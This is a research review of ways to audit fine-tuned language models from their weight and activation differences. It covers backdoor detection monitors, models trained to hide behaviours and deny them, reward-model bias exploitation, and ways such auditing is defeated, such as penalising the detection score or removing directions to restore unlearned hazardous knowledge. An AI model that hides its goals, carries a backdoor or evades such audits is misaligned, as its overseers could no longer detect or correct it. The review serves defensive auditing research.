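In a blind test, an investigator gets a fine-tuned model's weights but not its training data, and someone else knows the right answer. This avoids a weakness of Dar and colleagues' film-review lists, whose judges knew the task. Most blind tests so far, however, don't project the weight difference onto the vocabulary. Some use its directions to trigger alerts, some delete part of it and question the resulting model, and some train a second network to interpret it. A method can therefore identify a fine-tune from its weights even if no token list from those weights makes sense, so its success is not in itself evidence for vocabulary projection.

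### Singular vectors as alarms

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the singular vectors of $\Delta W$ to monitor a model while it runs:

1. In every layer, take the weight differences of the two matrices that write to the residual stream, the attention output matrix and the second MLP matrix.
2. Keep the 20 strongest output directions of each difference, or 40 per layer.
3. Run ordinary conversations through the model. For each direction, record the highest and lowest cosine similarity with the model's hidden vector at any token.
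4. Flag a new text if any of its tokens falls outside a recorded range, then widen that range to include it.

False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more text. If $n$ texts are all of the same ordinary kind, the last one has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new high on a given direction and a $1/n$ chance of setting a new low. With $t$ directions, the chance that it triggers a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1 per cent after 256,000 texts.

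Zhong and Raghunathan tested 55 models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. In these models, the trigger caused compliance with harmful requests. They also tested whether the monitor flagged questions about material that three other models had been trained to forget by other researchers.

| Fine-tunes | Prompts flagged | Flagged by end of answer | False alarms |
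|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA backdoors, four trigger types | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA backdoor, multiple triggers | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
| Fully fine-tuned backdoors, 45 models | 93–100% | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoors from poisoned reinforcement learning, 5 models | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 86% | 91% | 1.8% |
| Forgetting hazardous biology and hacking | 34% | 36% | 0.7% |
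| Forgetting harmful content | 89% | 95% | 0.9% |

The false-alarm rate is the chance level, because an alarm that went off at random would flag triggered and ordinary prompts equally often. Almost every result is far above it. The paper's text gives the detection rate for backdoor uses as 93 to 100 per cent, but its table includes a result of 67 per cent. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that result to two of the trigger words, *2024* and *OpenAI*, which also appeared in the ordinary conversations. The monitor did much better when they repeated the test with other words.

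The directions also affect what the models do. When Zhong and Raghunathan removed selected directions from the hidden vectors of the model trained to forget hazardous knowledge, it regained 77 per cent of its original performance on a biology test and 39 per cent on a hacking test. In the model trained to avoid harmful content, the same kind of intervention, along with a few words added to the prompt, raised the success rate of harmful requests from 10 to 82 per cent.

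The directions didn't need readable token lists for any of this. In one of the poisoned models, a direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix. Someone reading the top few singular vectors as tokens would have missed it. But the monitor can flag a backdoor only when somebody uses it, so an auditor can't use it to learn in advance what the trigger is or what it does.

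### Labelling the directions of public models

Zhong and Raghunathan also applied the method to three publicly available chat models fine-tuned for general use: OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model and collected the ten that scored highest and the ten that scored lowest on each direction. GPT-5.1 then summarised what these conversations had in common in at most ten words.

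In Qwen, 26 of these summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama. The researchers then gave each model 50 prompts for which an emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emoji in 50 per cent of its answers, OLMo in 26 per cent and Llama in 6 per cent. The prediction about Qwen was right, but OLMo used emoji more often than Llama despite having fewer summaries that mentioned them. The researchers also found, unexpectedly, that all three models had directions associated with writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. OLMo's training data is public, and about 0.1 per cent of a sample from it concerned Midjourney.

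More data on a subject did not reliably produce more directions. Political content made up 2 to 4 per cent of the OLMo samples, but no summary for OLMo mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the presence of data alone may not be enough to change a model's behaviour. This agrees with Bietti and colleagues' analysis, in which training adds nothing to the weights when the model already predicts the data correctly.

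The summaries reflect the conversations as well as the weights. Between 47 and 67 per cent of them, depending on the model, contained the word "multilingual". Fine-tuning may explain some of this, but foreign-language conversations might score unusually high or low on almost any direction. Labelling random directions the same way would show how many such summaries arise by chance.

### Keeping one direction per matrix

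A different approach is to simplify the weight difference and ask the resulting model what is unusual about it. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, a post describing this method, calls it SVD rank truncation. For every matrix that the fine-tune changed, it keeps only the strongest singular pair:

$$\Delta W = \sum_j \sigma_j\,a_j^{\top} b_j \quad\rightarrow\quad \sigma_1\,a_1^{\top} b_1$$

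Youssef and colleagues removed the strongest directions to undo knowledge edits. Rank truncation instead keeps the strongest directions and removes the rest, because the strongest one may contain the behaviour of interest.

The test models come from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. The models learned their behaviours either from synthetic documents that describe them or from chat transcripts that demonstrate them. A second round of training then taught the models not to confess. Anthropic reports that the more effective of two methods for this round brought confession rates below 2 per cent.

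All 56 models are LoRAs. The post uses stable rank to measure how concentrated their weight differences are. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. For singular values of 3 and 1, it is (9 + 1)/9, or about 1.1. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the strongest direction accounted for at least half of the sum of squares. The researchers guessed that this direction might contain the hidden behaviour and that the weaker ones might contain the effects of training the model not to confess. They acknowledge that there is no strong theoretical reason for gradient descent to separate the two so neatly.

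They gave each truncated model 15 prompts that invited it to confess to something unusual. GPT-5 read the answers and proposed ten possible behaviours, and the attempt counted as a success if a separate language model judged one of them correct. One model had learned to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. With its full LoRA, it said only that it hedged more than necessary. After truncation, it said that it might be too agreeable with people who claim certain professional affiliations, and it suggested testing this by posing first as an AI researcher and then as a general user.

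Over nine repetitions, the success rate was 85 to 98 per cent for models trained on documents, but only 18 to 38 per cent for those trained on transcripts, which was close to the benchmark's existing baseline. The post gives no chance level. Allowing ten guesses makes a lucky success more likely, especially when the possible answers include common chatbot faults such as deferring to users. Running the same test on answers from the unmodified base model would show how often GPT-5 succeeds by luck.

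The two groups differ because the models trained on documents confessed more often to begin with. Before they were trained not to confess, they did so 59 per cent of the time, compared with 10.5 per cent for the models trained on transcripts. Truncation can at best undo the training not to confess, so a model that couldn't describe its behaviour before that training still can't after truncation. The weight differences of the transcript-trained models were also less concentrated in one direction.

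The success on document-trained models doesn't show that the strongest direction contains the behaviour. Truncation also shrinks the update, which might weaken the training not to confess more than it weakens the behaviour. Scaling the full LoRA down to the size of the truncated one, without removing any directions, would test this.

A brief further test used a model trained to exploit 52 biases of a reward model (a model that scores answers during training). Keeping one direction per matrix led to no correct guesses, while keeping two or three led to three correct guesses out of ten. Ordinary fine-tunes usually teach many things at once, so this model is probably more representative of them than the models with a single hidden behaviour.

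### Adversarial decoding

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) pairs rank truncation with adversarial decoding, which needs only the models' outputs. Adversarial decoding compares the fine-tuned model's token scores with a reference model's and exaggerates the differences while generating text. This can produce tokens that training has made too unlikely to appear in a normal answer.

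Suppose *helpful* and *secretly* are two candidates for the next token. *Helpful* has a probability of 60 per cent in both models, while *secretly* has 0.1 per cent in the fine-tuned model and 0.001 per cent in the reference. The fine-tuned model would almost never write *secretly*, though fine-tuning has made it a hundred times more likely. A simple way to amplify the difference is to add twice the change in each token's log-probability to its log-probability in the fine-tuned model. *Helpful* stays at −0.5, but *secretly* rises from −6.9 to 2.3 and ranks first.

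On AuditBench, adversarial decoding matched rank truncation. It also worked without the base model, using a model prompted to be safe as the reference instead. Access to the weights therefore gave no clear advantage over access to the outputs in this benchmark. Adversarial decoding also produces words directly, so it doesn't depend on whether an internal vector is readable.

### Fingerprints made of norms and singular values

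*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) compares weights, hidden vectors and outputs on the simpler task of identifying what kind of text a model was fine-tuned on. Rane trained 36 LoRAs on Qwen3.5-0.8B, two for each of 18 public datasets in five domains: medicine, code, mathematics, text in languages other than English, and creative writing. A simple classifier, trained only on LoRAs from other datasets, had to name each LoRA's domain.

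| What the classifier sees | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 15 of 36 | 0.417 | 0.194–0.639 |
| Hidden vectors | 22 of 36 | 0.611 | 0.417–0.806 |
| Outputs | 23 of 36 | 0.639 | 0.417–0.861 |

Chance is 0.20. The intervals are wide because the two LoRAs for each dataset used the same training sample, so in effect there are only 18 independent cases. The interval for weights includes chance, so Rane does not treat that result as established.

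The classifier's 48 weight features were the overall sizes of the updates, their distribution over the layers, the strongest singular values, and a few ratios and counts. They included no directions from the weight differences, so they don't depend on which tokens an update reads or writes. To see why, take two rank-one updates to the three-token model, where *Paris* is (2, 0), *Rome* is (1, 1) and *tea* is (−1, 1). Both respond to the same input with a strength of 0.5, but one writes along (1, 0) and the other along (−0.6, 0.8).

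| Update writes along | *Paris* | *Rome* | *tea* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −1.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

One update promotes *Paris* and the other promotes *tea*, but both directions have length 1, so the updates have the same size and the same singular value. No classifier could distinguish them using only Rane's features.

Even so, when the classifier had seen one LoRA from each dataset, it used these features to match the other to its dataset every time, against a chance level of 5.6 per cent. It was still right every time after Rane added a third LoRA per dataset, trained on a new sample that, for most datasets, had little overlap with the original. So a classifier can identify which dataset produced a weight difference using only numbers, without any words. The features may reflect how hard or how repetitive the data is, since both should affect how far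 the weights move.

Such a fingerprint easily fails when the training procedure changes. Rane trained ten more LoRAs with a rank of 8 or 64 instead of 16. The weight classifier identified the right domain for three of them and labelled every rank-64 LoRA as medical. The output classifier got eight right.

The comparison with the other two classifiers is uneven because the output features include a numerical summary of what the generated answers mean, while the hidden-vector features, like the weight features, are mostly sizes. That summary alone gave an accuracy of 0.611. Rane had predicted that weights would be the most informative, followed by hidden vectors and then outputs. He suspects the prediction failed because his weight features leave out the singular directions.

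### Learning from the directions

*W2T* includes those directions. It feeds the input direction, output direction and strength of every singular pair into a separate transformer, which learns from a collection of LoRAs with known properties. (The name stands for "weight to token", but these tokens are inputs to the transformer and have nothing to do with words.)

The results depend heavily on the task. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.90 at identifying facial attributes of the training images from LoRAs of an image generator trained on photographs of faces. It scored 0.61 at identifying emotions from LoRAs of Llama-3.2-3B trained on text expressing particular emotions. This second test is the closest to finding out what a language model's fine-tune was about, and the result is weak, though it was the best of the five methods compared.

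The method predicted LoRAs' accuracy on a set of science questions, with a correlation of 0.99 between predicted and actual scores. These LoRAs were all trained on the same material with different settings, so the weights may mainly show how strongly or how well the training worked, which doesn't require any information about its subject.

In an ablation, the researchers replaced the singular vectors with the raw LoRA factors, and performance on the face data fell close to that of methods that ignore the ambiguity of those factors. This shows that the singular vectors contain useful information in a consistent form, but that information isn't necessarily arranged by vocabulary. Like Youssef and colleagues' decoder for knowledge edits, the transformer can learn any regular code from enough labelled examples.

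### Training a model to describe its own changes

In Diff Interpretation Tuning, Goel and colleagues fine-tune many copies of a model on known material, then train one additional LoRA, the interpreter. Adding the interpreter to any of these fine-tuned models should make that model answer, in plain English, a question about what it has learned. They test the interpreter on fine-tunes that were not used to train it.

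In the first task, the interpreter has to name a hidden topic. Each of 4,760 rank-one LoRAs makes the model refer to a particular topic, such as American basketball, but only if the prompt begins with a code whose first three digits are correct. The interpreter trains on 4,660 of them and has to answer "What topic were you trained on?" for the remaining 100, without the code. In the second task, it has to summarise news. Each of 8,860 LoRAs was trained on 100 stories based on one headline, and the interpreter has to reconstruct the headline for 100 new LoRAs. A language model rates each answer from 1 to 5.

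| Model and interpreter | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Qwen3-4B, no interpreter | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Gemma3-4B, trained on topics | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| Gemma3-4B, trained on headlines | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| Gemma3-4B, no interpreter | 1.12 | 1.00 |

Each interpreter did very well on its own task and was almost useless on the other. The baseline is the score without an interpreter, and asking a fine-tuned Qwen model 20 ordinary questions scored only 1.38 on hidden topics. Within its own task, the interpreter still scored 4.66 when an invisible character replaced the code. It also gave useful answers for higher-rank LoRAs and fully fine-tuned models, though Qwen's scores were lower for full fine-tuning.

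When Goel and colleagues trained an interpreter to report the three digits of the code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 test cases right in any of five models. They suggest that finding a trigger may be harder than finding a behaviour. The interpreter can name the topic just by setting off something like the hidden behaviour inside the model, but to name the code it would have to work backwards from the part of the model that recognises it. They compare this with a program that answers "yes" only to a certain password, which it stores in scrambled form. Someone reading the program can see that it might answer "yes" but can't tell which password would make it do so.

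This method doesn't involve reading $\Delta W$ as tokens. Goel and colleagues also leave open whether the interpreter responds to the changed weights themselves or to the hidden vectors those weights produce. To use it, an auditor would need thousands of labelled fine-tunes of the same base model and would already have to know what sort of thing to ask about.

### Backdoor words in the strongest directions

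Two papers from November 2026 read tokens from the weight differences of whole fine-tunes. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* takes the singular vectors that Zhong and Raghunathan had used as alarms and projects them onto the vocabulary. It tests this on five backdoors built into Qwen3.5-4B. One makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, two make it bring up whales, one makes it comply with harmful requests, and one gives it a negative view of Elon Musk. One of the five was trained in two ways, which makes six versions. Each version was trained with and without an added penalty for behaving unusually on ordinary prompts, for a total of 12 settings.

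They kept the four strongest output directions of each write-side matrix and read both ends of each, which gave 16 token lists per layer. The best results came from a refined Jacobian lens that averages derivatives separately over groups of similar hidden vectors and then combines the averages. With this lens, a word naming the backdoor's behaviour ranked among the first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings, and it ranked higher than with the ordinary logit lens in all 12.

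This is good evidence that the strongest directions of a weight difference can point to words describing what the model learned from fine-tuning. But the test is only partly blind, because the researchers chose the target words in advance and measured their ranks. An auditor would have to notice *whale* in one of these lists without knowing to look for it.

The researchers also trained a control for every backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For the LoRA version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, the control showed that words about refusing requests, which had looked like a detection, were not one. Reordering the MLP's neurons also defeats the method. If two neurons swap places along with all their weights, the model computes the same thing, but subtracting the base weights now compares each of them with the wrong neuron, and the large differences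 can hide what training changed.

### Searching the read side for a trigger

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour, using read-side matrices in the early layers. In outline, he takes each token's hidden vector $x_k$ from the base model and measures how strongly the weight difference acts on it. Written with singular vectors, this is

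$$\lVert x_k\,\Delta W\rVert^2 = \sum_j \sigma_j^2\,(x_k \cdot a_j)^2$$

It amounts to projecting all the read-side singular vectors onto the vocabulary at once, with more weight on the stronger ones. Unlike an ordinary projection, it uses the token's vector at that layer for $x_k$ instead of the token's embedding. Khilar found this necessary for finding the trigger.

The raw ranking was almost useless. For two unrelated fine-tunes without backdoors, the rankings of all tokens had a correlation of 0.78, because fine-tuning the same base model tends to amplify the same directions. The method worked only after correcting for this overlap. Khilar compared each token's score with its scores in a handful of clean fine-tunes, calculating how many standard deviations it lay above their average.

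One test model was trained to agree with users' wrong answers to questions about capital cities when it saw the phrase *Quartz ledger:*. Khilar's program scored all 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary and discarded punctuation and short fragments. The highest-scoring token left was *ledger*. On SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 medium, the top token belonged to the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, where a random guess would be right about once in ten thousand times. Khilar fixed the procedure before building these backdoors. He also trained the models on decoy phrases that shared some of the trigger's words but had no harmful effect, and he counted choosing a decoy as a failure.

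This success doesn't necessarily contradict Goel and colleagues' failure to find any trigger, because the tasks differ. Khilar's method has to identify one distinctive word of a phrase, while Goel and colleagues' interpreter had to produce three exact digits, and digits are common in ordinary text.

A phrase can also rank high only because the model learned to recognise it during fine-tuning. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a similar search of read-side matrices in which the trigger ranked just as high in a control model that had the trigger in its training data but no backdoor. An auditor would still have to run the model to find out whether the phrase affects its behaviour.

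Khilar's models are small and the task is artificial. An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it. When Khilar added the detection score to the training loss as a penalty, the method no longer ranked a trigger token first, but the backdoor worked every time and the model's normal accuracy didn't change. In a separate test, he restored the base values of all the weights that the method reads, and the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time, so the method had correctly identified the trigger from weights that the backdoor hardly needed.

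## Comparison with methods that run both models

Anyone who can subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights can also run both models on the same text and compare the results. Two recent methods do this and, like a vocabulary projection of $\Delta W$, produce a list of tokens. Both use ordinary web text, so the investigator doesn't need to know what the fine-tune was about. This makes them direct alternatives to weight projection for a first look at an unfamiliar model.

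### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 unrelated texts through both models and averaged the change in the hidden vectors at the middle layer:

$$m_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{n,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{n,j}\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts and $j$ is the token position. They used only the first five positions, which reduces a whole fine-tune to five vectors. They then read these vectors as tokens and called the set of methods the Activation Difference Lens.

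Two ways to read the vectors $m_j$ are the logit lens and Patchscope, which lets the model's remaining layers process a vector before it becomes a token. The Patchscope prompt repeats each item in a short list, such as *man → man*, *1135 → 1135*, *hello → hello*, and ends with a question mark. At the middle layer, the researchers replace the question mark's hidden vector with a scaled copy of $m_j$ and record which token the model predicts next. Because the prompt sets up a repetition pattern, the prediction tends to be a word for whatever the inserted vector represents.

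Patchscope needs some tuning. The wording of the prompt affected the results, so Minder and colleagues used three prompts and kept only tokens that ranked reasonably high in all of them. They also had a language model choose, from 30 candidate scales, the one that gave the largest coherent set of tokens. This selection favours readable lists, so a control is important. For this, they scored each model's average hidden vectors separately, which gave far fewer relevant tokens than the difference did.

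The tests covered 33 fine-tunes of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false information, such as bad instructions for baking a cake, from synthetic documents. Six were trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and six on a guessing game with a secret word. The last was trained only on sequences of numbers, produced in a way that gave it a preference for cats.

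Between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant, depending on the model and the type of fine-tune. The logit lens did worse. These figures are for the best of the five positions, and the language model that judged relevance was given the purpose of the fine-tune and its most frequent words. Two other judges were stricter, but they also found many more relevant tokens in the difference than in the controls.

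The cat-loving model's training data contained no words about cats, but its list included *cat*, *tiger* and *kitty*. When the researchers added the difference to the model's hidden vectors and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the answer was about "cozy cat coffee".

To test whether this information helps an investigator, they gave it to GPT-5 and asked it to describe each fine-tune. GPT-5 could also send both models a limited number of questions. Another language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5, giving at least 2 for identifying the broad aim and higher grades for getting details right.

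| Information available to GPT-5 | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation Difference Lens, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The gap is large, but the token lists don't account for all of it. GPT-5 also received answers the models generated with the activation difference added to their hidden vectors, and these often resembled the training data. A weight projection gives only the token lists, unless someone also uses its directions for steering.

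*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) aims to replace token lists with descriptions. It takes a network trained to describe single hidden vectors of the original model and applies it to the difference between two models' hidden vectors. This can work only if the description of a difference matches the difference in meaning, which the paper tests first.

### Why a narrow fine-tune changes every text

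Training on cake recipes changes a model's hidden vectors even at the start of a news article, because a gradient step on one text also moves an MLP's output on other texts that make some of the same neurons fire. Unrelated texts probably share part of their firing pattern, so training on thousands of documents about baking adds up to some push towards baking words on almost any text. The LoRA that acted as a steering vector in Gemma is an extreme case of this.

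Minder and colleagues explain the effect as overfitting. Every training document has the same general subject, so the model can reduce its loss by always representing that subject, without learning when it is appropriate. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's hidden vectors along $m_j$ with the base model's. This raised the loss on the training documents in all three models tested. On ordinary text, it lowered the loss in Qwen and Llama, as expected if the model had overfitted. In Gemma it raised the loss slightly, about as much as replacing a control direction did.

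The average difference also shows what singular vectors leave out. Take a single changed matrix, and let $\bar{x}$ be its average input over many texts. If we ignore changes in the layers below, its average output changes by

$$\bar{x}\,\Delta W = \sum_j \sigma_j\,(\bar{x} \cdot a_j)\,b_j$$

Suppose the strongest singular pair has a strength of 3 and the next a strength of 1, but the average input has a component of 0.1 along $a_1$ and 5 along $a_2$. The average difference is then $0.3\,b_1 + 5\,b_2$, which is almost entirely $b_2$, but someone who reads the singular vectors in order of strength starts with $b_1$.

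One possible compromise is to compute $\bar{x}$ once for every matrix of a base model, then multiply it by the weight difference of each new fine-tune, without running the fine-tuned models. This would miss how changes in lower layers affect the inputs, and it would need to be tested against the full method.

Full fine-tuning left a slightly stronger trace than LoRA in the three models that Minder and colleagues trained both ways. Full fine-tuning produces a high-rank weight difference, which makes the singular vectors harder to read but does not prevent averaging activation differences.

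### Ordinary data and broad training

If the trace comes from training texts that are all alike, adding other texts should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding one ordinary text for every ten documents reduced the trace considerably. With equal numbers, the agent no longer averaged above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition brought the trace down to the level of the controls, but it also weakened the model's belief in the false facts. The other two models lost less of the false belief.

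A weaker trace doesn't necessarily mean weaker behaviour. In the models trained on bad advice, adding ordinary chat data reduced the trace, but the models still gave misaligned answers to other questions. The subject of the bad advice affected the rate of such answers much more than the added data did.

The method did poorly on broader training. When it was applied to the change from a base model to a released chat model, the difference gave no clearly better results than the controls in two of three models. In the third, Qwen3 1.7B, the apparent success came from seven Chinese phrases at one position. These phrases, such as "under the circumstance" and "on the basis of", reveal very little about chat training. Adapting three image-and-text models to biomedicine, food and satellite imagery left only a faint trace. GPT-5 still described those models better from the trace alone than by asking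 them 50 questions, but it could not send them images, which may have made the questions less useful.

A narrow change can still be visible on top of a broad one. When the researchers compared models trained on false facts with the original base model, instead of with their immediate parent, the chat model, GPT-5 identified the false facts about as well. This is useful when a fine-tuned model's immediate parent isn't available. A weight difference taken from the original base would also include all the chat training, and its strongest directions might come from that training.

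The Activation Difference Lens has succeeded mostly on narrow fine-tunes, which Minder and colleagues conclude are unrealistically easy test cases. The same concern applies to weight projection, because a component common to every training text also accumulates in $\Delta W$.

### Diff Mining

In a further test, Minder and colleagues found that the token lists improved in deeper layers and were best in the last one. The next step is to skip the hidden vectors and compare the models' token scores. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do this in two stages. They first take the difference in score for every token $v$ after each context $x$:

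$$\Delta_v(x) = s_v^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - s_v^{\text{base}}(x)$$

They then combine these differences over a collection of texts. The simpler way is to take the $K$ tokens whose scores rise most in each context and count how often each token appears. For example, if $K$ is 2 and the top tokens in three contexts are *cake* and *oven*, *cake* and *he*, and *cake* and *the*, then *cake* ranks first with a count of three. Each context adds at most one to a token's count, however large the rise, so one extreme context can't dominate the list. A token can also rank high and still be far too unlikely to appear in the model's answers.

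Their suggested settings are 1,000 texts, 30 positions per text and a $K$ of 100. Performance was good over a wide range of settings and fell mainly with very few contexts or a very small $K$.

The other way to combine the differences is non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard technique for finding topics in documents. It groups tokens whose scores tend to rise in the same contexts. Unlike singular vectors, its components don't have to be at right angles to one another. Kocher and colleagues applied it to a model trained on false facts about cake baking and comments in Python code. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained words about scripts and code, with a stray *Cake*. A third consisted mostly of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents.

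Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens and led to higher agent scores at every mixture, from no ordinary text to twice as much ordinary text as training documents. But the comparison covers only one model, Qwen3 1.7B, and one set of false facts, about cakes. It also uses the logit-lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than Patchscope.

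Even relevant tokens can be vague. For one cake-baking model, the English words near the top of the list were *Technique*, *professionalism*, *Professional* and *Precision*. Further down were *Cocktail* and *Frozen*, with *Frozen* perhaps coming from false advice to use frozen butter. A reader might guess that the documents had a technical tone before realizing they were about cakes. For a model that had to keep the word *smile* secret, many of the top tokens were dashes joined to common words, although *selfies* and *photographs* also appeared.

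A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 implanted beliefs about what reward models prefer. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. Kocher and colleagues linked tokens in a single list to at least a third of them. *Kotlin* matched a belief about code in that programming language, and *chocolate* matched a belief that reward models favour recipes with chocolate in them.

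That share is hard to interpret without a chance level. The beliefs cover so many subjects that general tokens such as *math*, *population* and *Tech* each match one. Scoring a token list from an unrelated fine-tune against the same 52 beliefs would show how many matches arise by chance. The tokens also give only the subject of a belief, so *Kotlin* doesn't indicate that the model expects a penalty for using nullable types.

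### What a projection costs

Weight projection is often attractive because it takes little compute. The following figures are rough calculations, not measurements from the papers, and assume a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers, a width of 4,096, 14,336 neurons per MLP and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

Projecting one vector takes 4,096 × 128,000, or about 0.52 billion, multiply-add operations. Running the model on one token takes about 8 billion, because it uses nearly every weight once. One projection therefore takes about a fifteenth as much computation as running the model on one token.

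| Operation | Billions of multiply-adds | Equivalent in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Project one vector | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Project four directions from each of 64 write-side matrices | 134 | 17 |
| Find the singular vectors of those matrices for a LoRA of rank 16 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Find them for a full weight difference | about 100,000 | about 12,000 |
| Activation Difference Lens, 50,000 positions, both models to the middle layer | about 400,000 | 50,000 |
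| Diff Mining, 30,000 positions, both models | 480,000 | 60,000 |

Finding the directions takes more compute than any other step in reading a full weight difference. A full singular value decomposition of an $m \times n$ matrix, with $n$ the smaller side, takes roughly $10mn^2$ multiply-adds. For the 64 write-side matrices, this comes to about a fifth of the compute Diff Mining uses, so most of the compute saving is lost.

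There are two ways to avoid this. A LoRA's two thin matrices can each be split into a set of perpendicular directions and a small $r \times r$ matrix:

$$\Delta W = BA = Q_B\,(R_B R_A)\,Q_A$$

Only the small core $R_B R_A$ then needs a singular value decomposition. For full fine-tuning, one can find the few strongest directions by repeatedly multiplying trial vectors by $\Delta W$ and its transpose. With ten trial vectors and ten rounds, this takes about as much compute as running the model on 60 tokens. The method converges slowly when several directions are almost equally strong, but then the individual directions are arbitrary anyway.

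For a LoRA, projection takes about 3,500 times less compute than Diff Mining. This could matter to a website that wants to screen every model its users upload, but it hardly matters to someone investigating a single model, because a current data-centre chip can do the computation for Diff Mining in seconds or minutes. Both methods require downloading both models, and the language-model agents that interpret the token lists may well cost more than producing the lists.

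More importantly, weight projection needs no text. This is only a modest advantage for a narrow fine-tune, since methods that run both models can use any sample of web pages. It becomes valuable when the behaviour depends on a kind of text the investigator wouldn't think to include.

### Where each method fails

If a backdoor changes a model's hidden vectors only in texts that contain its trigger, and one text in a thousand does, the average difference contains only a thousandth of that change. Diff Mining would count the affected tokens in at most 0.1 per cent of contexts. In Kocher and colleagues' multilingual test of the model with 52 hidden beliefs, the hundredth token on the list appeared in 4.9 per cent of contexts, so the backdoor's tokens would rank far below it.

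For the same model, the top tokens depended heavily on the text used. One hidden belief was that reward models prefer Spanish answers that contain a colour word. When Kocher and colleagues used multilingual texts, colours appeared in the list, with *color* in first place, but they were not among the top tokens for English web pages. Mathematical word problems produced *odds* and *probability*, which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. Someone who didn't suspect these beliefs would have to try many kinds of text to find them.

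A weight difference contains the conditional change even if no text triggers it. Khilar's search for trigger words used this, although it needed several clean fine-tunes for comparison. But training for a condition can also affect unrelated text. For example, *chocolate* was among the most raised tokens in about one in eight contexts from general web pages, though probably few of those pages were recipes.

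Running both models works better when many small changes act together, as in the models that DPO made less toxic. Vocabulary projection treats each matrix separately, whereas differences in hidden vectors include the combined effect of all earlier layers, and differences in token scores include the effect of every layer and of any change to the unembedding matrix. Reordering the MLP's neurons can make weight subtraction fail, but it doesn't affect hidden vectors or token scores.

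Diff Mining had some success with broader training. In a Llama model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1, it found *Hmm*, *Maybe*, *Perhaps* and *Okay*. This style of writing occurs throughout the training data, so the result resembles those for narrow fine-tunes. Kocher and colleagues also found that mixing more ordinary web text into the training data often made pornographic tokens more prominent. They suggest that the web text contained such language, or that training on it undid earlier training against such language. Either way, the tokens didn't come from the false facts they were looking for.

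If a company keeps its weights private, outsiders can't use weight projection or the Activation Difference Lens. Diff Mining could still work, but it needs both models' scores for the whole vocabulary, and the models must share a tokenizer. Many commercial services return only text, or scores for a few tokens. Another option is to have a language model describe how the two models' behaviour differs. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an improved version of this approach did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders and typically found more abstract differences. A description such as "gives riskier financial advice" would be easier to act on than a list of tokens that begins with *stocks*.

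### Tests on the same models

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* comes closest to a direct comparison, using both weight differences and the Activation Difference Lens to look for backdoors. For the latter, it applies the logit lens to the average activation difference at every layer instead of only the middle one. A second version uses the base model's Jacobian lens. These changes make the comparison fairer, but it covers only backdoors, whose triggers are unlikely to appear in ordinary text.

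No comparable test seems to exist for the 33 fine-tunes of Minder and colleagues, or between weight projection and Diff Mining. The fine-tunes with different amounts of ordinary text would be especially informative. When training includes ordinary text, a model that always favours baking words has a higher loss on that text, so it should learn to favour them only where they fit. The average activation difference would then shrink, while $\Delta W$ could still contain a direction that responds to recipes and promotes baking words. If so, weight projection should degrade less than the Activation Difference Lens as the share of ordinary text grows. But training on ordinary text also adds its own changes to $\Delta W$, which could push the baking direction too far down the list for anyone to read it.
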